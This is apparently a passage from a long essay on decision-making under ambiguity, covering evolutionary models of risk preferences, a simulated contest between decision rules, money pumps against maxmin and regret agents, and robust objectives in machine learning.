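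To test the model, Chandra and colleagues tried to create the conditions in which it predicts cells are most likely to fluctuate. They grew yeast on ethanol, which lowers the levels of the enzymes behind *k*, starved the cells briefly and then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling down, but cells grown on glucose did not fluctuate. No cell kept oscillating, and at the time researchers had seen sustained oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions. The result agrees with the model's prediction about which cells should fluctuate, but does not test its numerical predictions.

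Later work also found sustained oscillations in single cells. Dodd and Kralj (2017), in *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, left yeast packed at the bottom of a closed tube for several hours, held the cells under a gel and added glucose. Up to 91% of the cells oscillated. *Emergence of collective oscillations in adaptive cells* notes that many studies have found individual cells oscillating, but that in others the individual oscillations disappeared along with the collective ones.

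Single yeast cells are therefore less stable than the 2011 experiment suggested. Dodd and Kralj also found that changes in acidity, which the two-variable model leaves out, were enough to drive the oscillations. Cells that oscillated for longer took longer to produce their first bud (correlation 0.61). This would be expected if oscillation harms cells rather than helping them, although cells in poor condition might both oscillate for longer and bud later.

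## Which decision rules survive in evolutionary models

Dormant seeds and yeast enzymes are products of selection, but they don't show which alternatives it eliminated. Researchers can compare decision rules directly by having them compete in mathematical models and simulations. In some of these models, selection favours the choices most people make about Ellsberg's urn, while in others it eliminates agents that maximize expected utility.

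### Risks that a whole population shares

Suppose every individual of some type has either 2 or 4 offspring, with an even chance of each, and then dies. If the individuals' luck is independent, about half of a large population has 2 offspring and half has 4. The population triples every generation, so it grows ninefold over two. If the luck is shared, everyone has 2 offspring in a bad generation and 4 in a good one. Two generations typically include one of each, and the population grows eightfold. After 20 generations, the type with independent luck is typically 3.2 times as large as the type with shared luck.

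Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection favours a type that is more averse to shared risk than to independent risk, even when the two gambles are identical for a single individual. Selection can even favour a gamble that gives the individual fewer offspring on average. Suppose an independent gamble gives each individual 2 or 4 offspring with equal probability, while a shared gamble gives an average of 2.1 in bad generations and 4.1 in good ones, which are equally likely. The shared gamble has the higher expected number of offspring, 3.1 rather than 3. But over one bad and one good generation it multiplies the population by only 8.61, while the independent gamble multiplies a large population by about 9. An expected-utility maximizer who wanted as many offspring as possible would take the shared gamble, and its type would eventually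 be outnumbered by one that took the independent gamble.

Robson's model covers any mixture of the two kinds of risk. Let ω stand for the circumstances that everyone shares in a generation, *s* for an individual's own luck, and ψ(ω, *s*) for the resulting number of offspring. The long-run growth rate is

V = Σ μ(ω) · ln[Σ ν(*s*|ω) · ψ(ω, *s*)]

where μ and ν are the probabilities of the shared circumstances and of individual luck. The inner sum averages over individuals, because a large population has nearly the average number of offspring in any given circumstances. The outer sum averages the logarithm over generations, as in the seed-bank example.

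When all risk is independent, maximizing V means maximizing expected offspring. When all risk is shared, it means maximizing the expected logarithm of offspring. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn, 2003) also proved that this rule outcompetes others. When both kinds of risk are present, no single utility function of an individual's own offspring gives the right choices, because the value of the same odds can depend on who else shares the outcome.

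The result also depends on the timing of reproduction. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a model by Robatto and Szentes in which individuals reproduce continuously and their birth and death rates don't depend on age. In this model the two kinds of risk are equally good, because a population that grows continuously at 2% for one year and 4% for the next ends up as large as one that grows at 3% for both. Robson and Samuelson found that the difference generally returns when age matters, for example because the young need time to mature, with independent risk usually but not always the better kind.

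People seem to treat risk they share with others slightly differently from risk they face alone. Robson and Robalino report an experiment in which each subject stacked up to 50 boxes and earned money for every box, unless a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. Subjects working alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average, whereas someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Subjects took less risk when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even when they had no influence over what the others earned. The effect was small, about the size of the difference between men and women. It disappeared when the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that a shot that hit the others' stacks tended to miss the subject's.

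### Ellsberg's choices as a growth strategy

Sadowski and Sarver (2024), in *Adaptive Preferences*, apply the growth formula to a small version of Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds one black ball and two others, which are equally likely to be both red, both yellow, or one of each. Every individual draws its own ball, but the mixture is the same for everyone in a generation. A winner has one offspring and a loser has none, so the share of winners is the growth factor.

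| Bet | Winners if both are red | If one of each | If both are yellow | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The type that grows fastest prefers black to red, and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", as most people do. An individual that cared only about its own expected offspring would be indifferent in both choices. The pattern doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, because if losers have one offspring and winners have two, the geometric means are 1.33, 1.30, 1.64 and 1.67, in the same order as in the table.

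Randomizing can help too. If everyone bets on the same unknown colour, red or yellow, the type dies out the first time neither unknown ball is that colour. If each individual flips its own coin to choose between red and yellow, a third of them win whatever the mixture, the same share as if everyone bet on black. A single coin flipped for the whole population would not help, because everyone would still make the same bet.

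This explanation of Ellsberg's choices works only if the unknown factor is shared. If every individual had a separately filled urn, selection would not favour one bet over the other in either pair. Sadowski and Sarver argue that ambiguity usually does concern shared factors, because people can learn the odds of independent risks by counting how often they strike others. For example, the unknown success rate of a new medical treatment is shared by all patients. Sadowski and Sarver accept that some ambiguity is not shared, and leave open whether people carry over to those cases a habit that selection favoured for shared factors.

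### Choices that an observer does not see

Sadowski and Sarver extend Robson's model by letting individuals take a second, hidden action at the same time as the visible one. An economist may see someone's choice of job but not their insurance. In biology, the hidden action can be a change in the body. Marine iguanas, for instance, can shrink by up to 20% when food is scarce.

Suppose an animal chooses where to look for food and prepares its body for either plenty or scarcity before it knows what it will find. With *z* units of food, it has on average √(*z* + 0.1) offspring if it prepared for plenty and ½√(*z* + 2) if it prepared for scarcity. These formulas, from one of Sadowski and Sarver's examples, give the following expected numbers of offspring.

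| Gamble | Prepared for plenty | Prepared for scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units for certain | 1.761 | 1.118 |
| 80% chance of 4 units | 1.683 | 1.121 |
| 25% chance of 3 units | 0.677 | 0.810 |
| 20% chance of 4 units | 0.658 | 0.811 |

The animal does best by choosing 3 units of food for certain over an 80% chance of 4, and a 20% chance of 4 over a 25% chance of 3. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of food divided by four, so the independence axiom requires the same choice in both. The animal maximizes its expected offspring by choosing the gamble and the preparation together, but an observer who sees only the gambles will record a violation of the axiom like the Allais choices.

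Here the claim that apparent irrationality is really maximization rests on a mechanism that a biologist could look for. But hidden actions make the theory very flexible. Sadowski and Sarver prove that suitable sets of hidden actions reproduce versions of several rules, including maxmin expected utility, so the triviality objection could apply again.

The model rules out agents that follow the maxmin rule when the odds are unknown but maximize expected utility when they are known. Agents with any attitude to ambiguity other than the one that follows from Robson's formula must also violate expected utility when the odds are known. The model also never produces a liking for ambiguity, although some people in an experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues preferred unknown odds when the chance of winning was small.

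### Sticking to a plan

New information creates a further puzzle. Suppose each individual learns whether its ball is yellow, and those whose ball isn't yellow can then choose between betting on red and black. Under the principle of consequentialism, they should ignore the payoff from a yellow ball, since they know they don't have one.

Sadowski and Sarver (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, calculate that selection favours breaking this principle. If yellow balls pay, individuals who didn't draw one should bet on red, so that two thirds of the whole type wins whatever the mixture. If yellow balls pay nothing, they should bet on black, which guarantees that a third wins. An individual with the same information and the same two bets should therefore choose differently depending on what yellow pays, even though it didn't draw yellow.

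Yellow balls are real outcomes for a genotype (the set of inherited instructions that members of a type share), because other members are drawing them at the same time. When yellow pays, those members do well if the urn holds many yellow balls, and a bet on red covers the case where it holds few.

The type would have planned these same choices before anyone drew a ball, because the plan and the later choice maximize the same growth rate. Its behaviour is therefore dynamically consistent. A lone agent has no relatives drawing the other balls, so this argument doesn't settle whether it could behave the same way without exposing itself to a money pump.

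### What the genotype maximizes and what the individual wants

In all these models, as in the seed-bank example, the lineage maximizes its long-run growth rate, even when its individual members violate expected utility theory.

Sometimes the individual can be described as a maximizer too. Robson and Robalino cite Curry, who showed that the successful type maximizes its *relative* offspring, meaning its own number divided by the average in the rest of the population. In the seed bank, with the best germination fraction of about 35%, the population doubles in good years and shrinks to 58% of its size in bad ones. A seed that germinates has 4 descendants in a good year, or twice the average, and none in a bad one. A dormant seed leaves 0.45 times the average in a good year and 1.55 times in a bad one. Relative offspring averages exactly 1 for both kinds of seed, so neither would gain by switching.

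This utility function is unusual because its value depends on what the other seeds do. If only 20% of the seeds germinated, germinating would give a seed an expected 1.32 times the average, and staying dormant would give it 0.92 times. Observers who looked only at a seed's own descendants would not find a stable preference.

Selection may also give individuals goals that differ from what the genotype maximizes. Robson and Robalino ask why animals want food instead of just wanting offspring. Suppose option A gives 2 offspring with a probability of two thirds and 1 otherwise, while option B reverses these odds. An individual that tries each option once and keeps whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random after a tie, picks the worse option a third of the time. An individual born with a taste for A always picks the better option, because its taste reflects the experience of many ancestors.

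An individual can inherit tastes, but not knowledge of where food is this week. Robson and Robalino therefore expect selection to fix what an individual values and leave the individual to work out how to get it. This resembles the case for general-purpose planners, but the individual need not calculate probabilities. Robson (2001), in *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?*, found that a simple rule of thumb that uses a utility function but no beliefs about probabilities can be optimal for the genotype.

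### A contest between decision rules

Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, simulated a direct contest between rules. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 400 cells, each with a randomly generated decision problem and a set of plausible probability distributions. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 100. A generation lasted 50 rounds, after which the 10% of agents with the lowest total payoffs died. Types that had earned more in total supplied more of the replacements. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 generations. The main competitors were:

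- Expected-utility agents, which held one distribution, drawn at random from the plausible set, and maximized their expected payoff under it.
- Maxmin agents, which applied the maxmin rule to the whole set.
- Regret agents, which calculated how far each option's expected payoff could fall short of the best option's under any plausible distribution, and chose the option whose largest shortfall was smallest. This is a form of minimax regret.

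When agents faced problems alone, the expected-utility agents usually took over if there were 5 or 7 options, and the regret agents usually took over if there were 3. Galeazzi and Rich found this surprising and did not explain why the winner changed.

The regret rule's success casts doubt on the claim that selection produces coherence. Suppose option A pays 8 in one state and 2 in another, option B pays 4 and 5, and the odds of each state are unknown. A falls short of the best available payoff by at most 3 and B by at most 4, so a regret agent picks A. Adding an option C that pays 0 and 9 raises A's largest shortfall to 7, while B's stays at 4 and C's is 8. The agent now picks B, even though it doesn't want C. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example and concludes that no single preference ranking can represent such an agent. Maxmin agents do have a stable ranking.

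However, the expected-utility agents were weak opponents. Suppose one option pays 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, another pays 45 for certain, and the chance of rain is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%. An expected-utility agent that picks its belief at random from this range bets on rain 58% of the time and earns 47.9 on average. A regret agent always bets on rain, because the expected payoff from that bet is at most 25 below that of the better option, while the safe option can be 35 below. It earns 50 on average. A maxmin agent takes the safe option and earns 45.

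A maximizer that assumed a 50% chance, the middle of the range, would also bet on rain and earn 50. In single-agent problems like these, no rule using the same information can do better on average than maximizing with the average of the possible distributions. The regret agents therefore beat maximizers with arbitrary beliefs, which is much easier than beating the best available maximizer. *Smart Transformations* (2015) also notes that minimizing expected regret and maximizing expected utility give the same choice when only one distribution is possible, so the two rules differ only in how they handle ambiguity.

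### Why ambiguity helped agents coordinate

Galeazzi and Rich then had neighbouring agents play games with each other. In games with random payoffs, the maxmin and regret agents did somewhat better than they had alone. With 3 options, they were about as successful as the expected-utility agents. With 7 options, the expected-utility agents were strongest overall, though both other types survived to the end in about a fifth of the runs.

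The result changed completely in coordination games, where the best reply to any choice is to make the same choice. Either the maxmin agents or the regret agents quickly took over every time. The maxmin agents were most successful with 3 options, and the two rules were about equally successful with 5 or 7.

Galeazzi and Rich tested whether an unfair advantage in coordination explained their results. Two maxmin agents facing the same game had the same set of distributions, so they made the same choice and coordinated automatically, whereas two expected-utility agents usually had different beliefs and could fail to coordinate. In one test, Galeazzi and Rich shifted the corners of each maxmin or regret agent's set by 0.05 in random directions, so that no two sets were identical, and the results hardly changed. In another, they gave all expected-utility agents the same belief in each game, but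 these agents still rarely survived.

One reason is that a shared belief can lead agents to coordinate on a poor outcome. The table gives an agent's payoffs in one of Galeazzi and Rich's examples.

| Own choice | Other agent picks I | Other agent picks II | Other agent picks III |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| II | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| III | 0 | 1 | 13 |

If the agents know nothing about what others will do, maxmin agents choose option II, where the worst payoff is 1, and regret agents choose option III, where the largest shortfall is 11. Expected-utility agents choose option I if they happen to think others are likely to choose it. Every type coordinates with its own kind, but the regret agents earn 13, the maxmin agents 12 and the expected-utility agents 11. With a different shared belief, the expected-utility agents would also have earned 13.

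The other reason is that maxmin and regret agents often make the same choice, so they can also coordinate with each other. Galeazzi and Rich left a second regret rule out of the games because it agreed with maxmin so often that both rules would have gained an unfair advantage. The outcome therefore depends partly on which rules the researchers include. They concluded that both reasons mattered after removing the maxmin agents and altruists, which left only regret agents, expected-utility agents with a shared belief and agents that chose at random.

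The researchers also tried games that penalize a near miss less than a wide one, such as one where two people try to meet in a town. Maxmin and regret agents tend to choose central options in these games, which limits how far they can be from the other player, and one of the two types usually took over. Replacing the grid with standard equations for population change gave nearly the same results. The general pattern also held with 13 options, although expected-utility agents did slightly better in some settings. With that many options, several types often survived together when near misses were penalized less.

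### Agents that never learn

None of the agents learned from experience; Galeazzi and Rich leave learning to future work. This matters a lot, because the problems and their plausible sets stayed the same throughout each run, which lasted up to 25,000 rounds. An expected-utility type that recorded the results and passed them on would soon have known the odds in the single-agent problems almost exactly. In a coordination game, a maximizer that knew how often its neighbours chose each option could pick the best reply, and no rule facing the same neighbours would earn more on average.

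Learning would probably help the other types too, but not always. According to *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* (British Society for the Philosophy of Science), an agent that starts with an extremely wide set of distributions can fail to narrow it, however much evidence arrives. The same work predicts that differences between learners with one distribution and learners with many will appear mainly in the short run. The success of maxmin and regret agents in coordination games is therefore strongest as evidence about encounters where agents must act before learning what others do.

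## Whether robust decision rules can be exploited in a sequence of choices

The usual argument for coherence relies on money pumps, in which a trader chooses offers in order to take an agent's money. The agents in Galeazzi and Rich's contests never met such a trader, only random problems and ordinary neighbours. Unlike the taxi passenger, a maxmin agent has a stable ranking of options, so nobody can use trades alone to bring it back to its original option with less money. But news that arrives between two trades can change its ranking.

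### A money pump for a maxmin agent

Ellsberg's urn is enough to construct a money pump. As before, 30 of the 90 balls are black, the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mixture, a winning bet pays 10, and utility equals money. The agent holds a bet on "black or yellow", which it values at 3.33. It values a bet on "red or yellow" at 6.67, so it pays 1 to swap. Someone then looks at the drawn ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent's new bet can win only if the ball is red.

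The agent updates every distribution in its set. If *r* is the fraction of red balls, Bayes' rule gives

P(black | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + *r*)

The chance of black is 1 if the urn has no red balls and 1/3 if it has no yellow ones. The chance of red therefore lies between 0 and 2/3. In their respective worst cases, the bet on red is now worth nothing and a bet on black is worth 3.33, so the agent pays another 1 to swap red for black.

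| Colour of the ball | Result without trading | Result after the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 8 |
| Red | 0 | −2 |
| Yellow | 10 | 9 |

The agent loses 2 if the ball is black or red. If it is yellow, the second trade never takes place and the agent loses 1. The trader doesn't need to know the mixture and could have charged almost 3.33 for each swap.

The agent changes its mind because ruling out yellow removes a hedge. A shortage of red balls meant a surplus of yellow ones, so "red or yellow" was safe as a pair. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a similar trap with a single fee to argue that the usual choices about the urn are irrational. The published version, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), prompted several replies in the same issue of *Economics & Philosophy*.

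Even when it receives no new information, a maxmin agent can miss a sure gain if offers come one at a time. So8res, a writer on the forum LessWrong, discusses a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and a second bet wins 60 cents on tails and loses 50 on heads. At the worst probability in that range, each bet loses 6 cents on average, so the agent refuses both, although together they pay 10 cents for certain. If the agent knows that both offers are coming, it accepts them.

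### Foreseeing the trap

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, one of the replies, accepts that walking into the urn trap is irrational. He explains that a theory of choice can combine any two of three features, but not all three:

- unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity;
- consequentialism, which means ignoring outcomes that can no longer happen;
- dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan that looked best beforehand.

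Each way out of the trap gives up at least part of one of them.

Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency. His agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them as fixed. In the urn example, it foresees that if it bought "red or yellow" it would end up back with "black or yellow", so it refuses the first trade. It loses no money, but it keeps a bet it values half as much as the alternative.

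Such an agent may also pay to remain ignorant. Suppose it already holds "red or yellow", which is worth 6.67 to it. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay 1 to switch to black. Before it learns whether the ball is yellow, it therefore faces a outcome of 9 if the ball is black, −1 if it is red and 10 if it is yellow, which is worth only 2.33 to it. The agent would pay up to 4.33 to avoid finding out. A trader who threatens to tell it could charge 4 for silence, leaving the agent 4 poorer, whatever the colour, than if the trader had stayed away.

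Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this aversion to information absurd, especially in people whose caution is supposed to come from a lack of information. Siniscalchi replies that the agent dislikes losing control over its later choice, not the information itself. He compares this to preferring an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. That preference doesn't show a taste for risk, because the gamble also pays more on average.

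One of his examples separates the two motives. The agent can choose between "black or yellow" and red alone, either immediately or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it could bind itself in advance, it would wait, then bet on red if the ball isn't yellow and on "black or yellow" if it is. That plan wins on red or yellow, so it is worth 6.67, compared with 3.33 for the best immediate choice. But an agent that can't bind itself knows it will switch to black, so the news is worth nothing to it. In a richer example, the inability to commit reduces the value of information without eliminating it.

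The two sides also disagree about whether it makes sense to want to restrict one's later choices in these cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept this wish in a smoker who throws away cigarettes, because the craving is a physical fact, but they say an agent's way of handling uncertainty is a mental tool that it can replace. Siniscalchi answers that an agent may reconsider its preferences carefully and still keep them, and that nobody has a good test for which urges are legitimate.

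His distinction between information and commitment is convincing, but it doesn't protect the agent from a trader who charges to withhold information. Selection acts on the 4 that the agent loses, whether or not the agent has reason to feel embarrassed. Bade proposes a milder inconsistency, in which the only information agents fail to update on is the result of an independent randomization, such as a coin toss. Information is then almost always valuable to them.

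### Keeping to the original plan

An agent can instead keep its bet on red after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, because betting on "red or yellow" was the best plan at the start. A trader can't make a sure profit from trades that the plan covers. If one plan pays more than another whatever the colour, it also has a higher worst-case value, so the agent never chooses the worse one.

The drawback is that outcomes that can no longer happen still influence the agent. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, an agent can pay a fee before the draw to win 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent then chooses between betting on black and betting on red. Paying is worthwhile if the fee is below 3.33. With a fee of 3, the agent pays and later bets on red, but with a fee of 4, it doesn't pay and later bets on black. It has the same information and the same two bets in both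 cases, so it seems to let a sunk cost affect its choice.

Siniscalchi points out that the fee affects the later bet only by determining which plan is best. The same difference would appear if the fee were zero and someone else decided whether yellow paid. But he shares some of the critics' discomfort. Hanany and Klibanoff developed a way of updating that discards the distributions that would make the agent change its mind, so that its beliefs support its plan. An agent that paid the fee of 3 would discard every distribution in which fewer than a sixth of the balls are red. It would then put the chance of red, given that the ball isn't yellow, at one third or more. An agent that hadn't paid would still allow for a chance of zero on the same evidence.

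In Siniscalchi's example, the urn holds at most 30 red balls. After the same announcement, the agent treats the odds as exactly even in one decision and as unknown in another. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to depend on information, but here it depends on a prize the agent can no longer win.

Sadowski and Sarver found that selection can favour keeping to the plan when relatives face the same mixture, but a lone agent has to justify the habit by the losses it prevents. The agent also has to work out a plan for every contingency in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that a Bayesian can wait to see which contingency occurs and work out the best action only for that one, which may be exponentially easier when there are many branches.

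A plan doesn't cover offers that the agent didn't foresee. If the offer to swap red for black comes as a surprise, the agent has to work out what it would have planned had it expected the offer. If it instead compares the two bets afresh, it still falls into the trap.

### Choosing beliefs that cannot conflict

The remaining option is to restrict the agent's set of distributions so that news never reverses its plans. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) identify the condition this requires, which they call rectangularity. Each distribution in the set implies a probability for each possible piece of news and updated probabilities after it. A set is rectangular if combining the news probabilities from one distribution with the updated probabilities from any others always gives a distribution in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that, given their other axioms, a maxmin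 agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule.

The set for Ellsberg's urn fails this test when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. One distribution in the set gives a 1/3 chance that the ball isn't yellow, and another gives a 1/3 chance that the ball is black if it isn't yellow. A rectangular set has to contain the combination of the two, which gives black a probability of 1/9, but the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use this conflict as an objection to the approach.

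Adding all the missing combinations changes the agent's valuations.

| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

The agent now prefers "black or yellow" from the start, so it never makes the first swap. It avoids the pump because it no longer makes one of the choices the rule was meant to explain, and because it ignores something it knows about the urn. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They find dynamic consistency natural in others, such as forecasting, where people often form beliefs one period at a time. If an agent's range for next month's growth doesn't depend on which distribution it considers for this month's, its set is rectangular without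 adjustment.

Rectangularity also depends on which news the agent expects. The original set is rectangular if the news is whether the ball is black, or if it reveals the exact colour. A trader who controls the news can exploit this. Suppose an agent with the rectangular set in the table expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, and holds a ticket that pays 2 unless the ball is red. In the worst case the ticket is worth 0.67 and a bet on black is worth 1.11, so the agent pays 0.4 to swap. The trader then announces instead that the ball isn't red. The ticket now pays 2 for certain and the bet on black is worth 1.43, so the agent pays 0.4 to swap back. If the ball is red, the agent loses only the first fee.

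Other rules for ambiguity face similar restrictions. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that smooth ambiguity, which averages over models with extra weight on the bad ones, needs a similar condition to be dynamically consistent. Ellis, in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, studies games in which players know their own type but not the types of others. If every player satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, then all of them, including any hedgers, act like expected-utility maximizers about the types of others.

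### Plans for news that may never come

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the critics test agents against plans those agents never made. An agent that swaps to "red or yellow" and later prefers black is inconsistent only if it was sure it would hear whether the ball was yellow. If it thought it might hear nothing, its first choice had to allow for two possibilities, one in which "red or yellow" is better and one in which black is. Hill proves that an agent can make the usual choices about the urn and still be consistent across all the news it thinks it might receive.

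If the agent is certain that it will learn only whether the ball is yellow, Hill's version of consistency requires a rectangular set, which doesn't produce the usual choices. A critic therefore has to show both that the agent has the usual preferences and that it expects to learn exactly this.

Hill also reinterprets the refusal of information. An agent that is consistent in his sense turns down free information only if accepting it would mean losing other information the agent expected. In his example, an investor knows that a drug has a one-in-three chance of performing normally, and expects to hear whether it does. Someone then offers to tell her whether it performs badly. She accepts if she will still get the report she expected, but may refuse if the new one replaces it, much as someone might refuse a free newspaper that replaced a better one.

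This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but a trader who always announces whether the ball is yellow can still collect both fees from an agent that thought silence was likely. Hill regards money-pump arguments as less threatening because they assume agents that fail to anticipate their own choices, but his agent may anticipate its choices perfectly and still misjudge the trader.

A maximizer can make that mistake too. Suppose it holds a bet that pays 10 if it rains, and thinks the chance of rain is 30%. It pays 1 to swap this for a bet on dry weather. A forecaster it trusts then predicts rain, so it raises its estimate to 80% and pays 1 to swap back. If the forecaster always predicts rain, a trader who knows this takes 2 from the maximizer whatever the weather. Coherence protects an agent only if the agent also has a correct model of how the information it receives is produced.

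The 2009 exchange did not settle why people make the usual choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people carry over a sensible habit from bets against opponents who can influence the odds. Someone who suspects that the other party filled the urn has good reason to prepare for the worst mixture. Siniscalchi doubts that so many experimental subjects, in several countries, are misapplying a habit, and notes that some experiments tried to control for it. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the founders of the field exposed real weaknesses in Bayesian theory, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

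### Minimax regret and the decoy

A minimax-regret agent's choice between two options can depend on a third option that it doesn't want, and a trader can exploit this even when no new information arrives. Suppose option A pays 5 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while option B pays nothing in a wet year and 4 in a dry one. The third option, C, loses 10 in a wet year and pays 8 in a dry one. The agent has no idea how likely each kind of year is.

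| Option | Wet year | Dry year | Largest shortfall if only A and B are available | Largest shortfall if C is available too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | −10 | 8 | n/a | 15 |

The agent picks A when the only options are A and B, but picks B when a third option is added. This violates the Chernoff condition, one of the standard axioms Hill lists, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be acceptable in any smaller menu that contains it.

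A trader who controls the menu can use C as a decoy. The agent holds A, and the trader offers it B for a fee of 2, or C for nothing. Keeping A could now leave the agent 8 short of the best option, taking C could leave it 15 short, and taking B could leave it 7 short after the fee. The agent takes B, so the trader never has to supply C. The trader then withdraws C and offers A back for 0.4. Returning to A could leave the agent 4.4 short and staying with B 4.6, so it returns to A. The agent is now 2.4 poorer, and the trader can bring back C and repeat the process. After ten rounds the agent has lost 24.

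A maxmin agent is immune to this trick, since adding C doesn't affect how it ranks A and B. A regret agent can protect itself by looking ahead. If it knows that C will disappear and that it will then buy A back, it sees that taking B would leave it with A minus 2.4, so it keeps A. It can also measure every shortfall from a fixed benchmark, such as 5 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one, whatever options are available. This keeps its ranking stable, with B always above A, but someone has to choose the benchmark.

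*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, defends context-dependent choice. It agrees with them that avoiding ambiguity for its own sake isn't fully rational, but argues that a rational agent should aim for robustness, which can justify violating the usual consistency conditions. This is reasonable when the options arise naturally, because nobody has chosen them to exploit the agent, but much riskier when they are set by someone who gains from the agent's choice.

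### Multiplier preferences and a changing penalty

An agent with multiplier preferences avoids these traps if it applies one fixed penalty to its final payoffs and updates its reference model by Bayes' rule, because it then chooses like an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose its best guess is that the urn's three colours are equally likely, and its trust parameter θ is 5. It values both "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" at 4.30. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, it values black and red at 2.83 each. It never has a reason to pay for a swap, but it also doesn't make the usual choices about the urn.

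The protection disappears if θ changes between choices. An even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 4.38 to an agent with θ = 20 and 2.83 to one with θ = 5. An agent that starts with θ = 20 and holds a sure 4 will pay 0.3 to swap it for the gamble. If θ then falls to 5 before the gamble is resolved, the agent will pay 1 to get the sure 4 back, for a total loss of 1.3. A trader who could predict or cause such changes could repeat this each time θ rose and fell.

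Resetting the reference model causes a similar problem. With θ = 5, the worst-case model gives the gamble an 88% chance of paying nothing. An agent that adopted that model as its new best guess, and then guarded against errors in it again, would value the gamble at only 0.54, down from 2.83, even though it had learned nothing about the coin to justify the drop.

Some robust-control models in economics limit the relative entropy between the feared models and the reference model instead of penalizing it. Epstein and Schneider examine a version by Hansen and Sargent in which the agent divides this limit among possible futures when it makes its plan. After news arrives, the agent keeps only the share that the worst-case model used for that future. The agent therefore carries out its original plan, but its ranking of other options can still reverse.

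The agent's choices also depend on events that didn't happen. In Epstein and Schneider's example, two households have the same wealth, news and future prices. The only difference is what one price would have been if other news had arrived, yet the households' consumption plans differ from then on. If the agent instead started each period with the full limit, it would fear more in total than it had planned for, and might abandon its plan.

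### What a trader has to know

Traders need different kinds of control and knowledge to exploit these agents. The losses below are those in the examples.

| Agent | What the trader uses | What the trader must know | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, judging each offer alone | News between two trades | How the agent will react to the news | 1 or 2 per urn |
| Maxmin, predicting its own choices | A threat to reveal news | That the agent can't bind itself | 4 |
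| Maxmin, with a rectangular set | Unexpected news | Which news the agent planned for | 0.4 or 0.8 |
| Minimax regret, judging each menu alone | A decoy option | Roughly how the agent compares payoffs | 2.4 per round |
| Multiplier, with a changing θ | Trades before and after the change | When θ will change | 1.3 per change |

The trader doesn't need to know the odds better than the agent does in any of these cases. But a trader who misjudges the agent risks a loss. If the maxmin agent buys "red or yellow" and then keeps to its plan, the trader has exchanged a bet that wins on black for one that wins on red, and will lose 9 after the fee if the ball is red.

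The money-pump argument therefore doesn't show that every robust agent faces a sure loss. A maxmin agent can avoid one by planning ahead and keeping to its plan. So can a regret agent, because if one plan does worse than another in every state, its largest shortfall is also bigger. A desert plant is at little risk from these traps, because droughts and diseases don't come in a sequence designed to exploit its decision rule. A trading program that judges each offer separately and deals with the same counterparties every day is at much greater risk, because they can learn its rule by watching it trade.

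## Robust and risk-sensitive objectives in machine learning

Developers can try to protect a trading program, or any other learning agent, by changing what they train it to maximize. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward in the training environment. If the agent can observe everything relevant, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve the highest possible average without ever randomizing, so the agent gains nothing by keeping an alternative available. A hedge raises average reward only if the problem it guards against occurs during training, as it did when Venkataraman and Seiler added random perturbations. Even then, an agent that does well on average may fail badly under the worst perturbations.

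### Four cautious objectives

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the least favourable data distribution near the one that produced the training data. If *w* stands for the model's adjustable numbers and P for the training distribution, the problem is

min over *w* of max over Q near P of E_Q[loss(*w*)]

The distributions that count as near form the uncertainty set, which the designer chooses.

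A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions and rewards, and by the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a set 𝒫 at every step:

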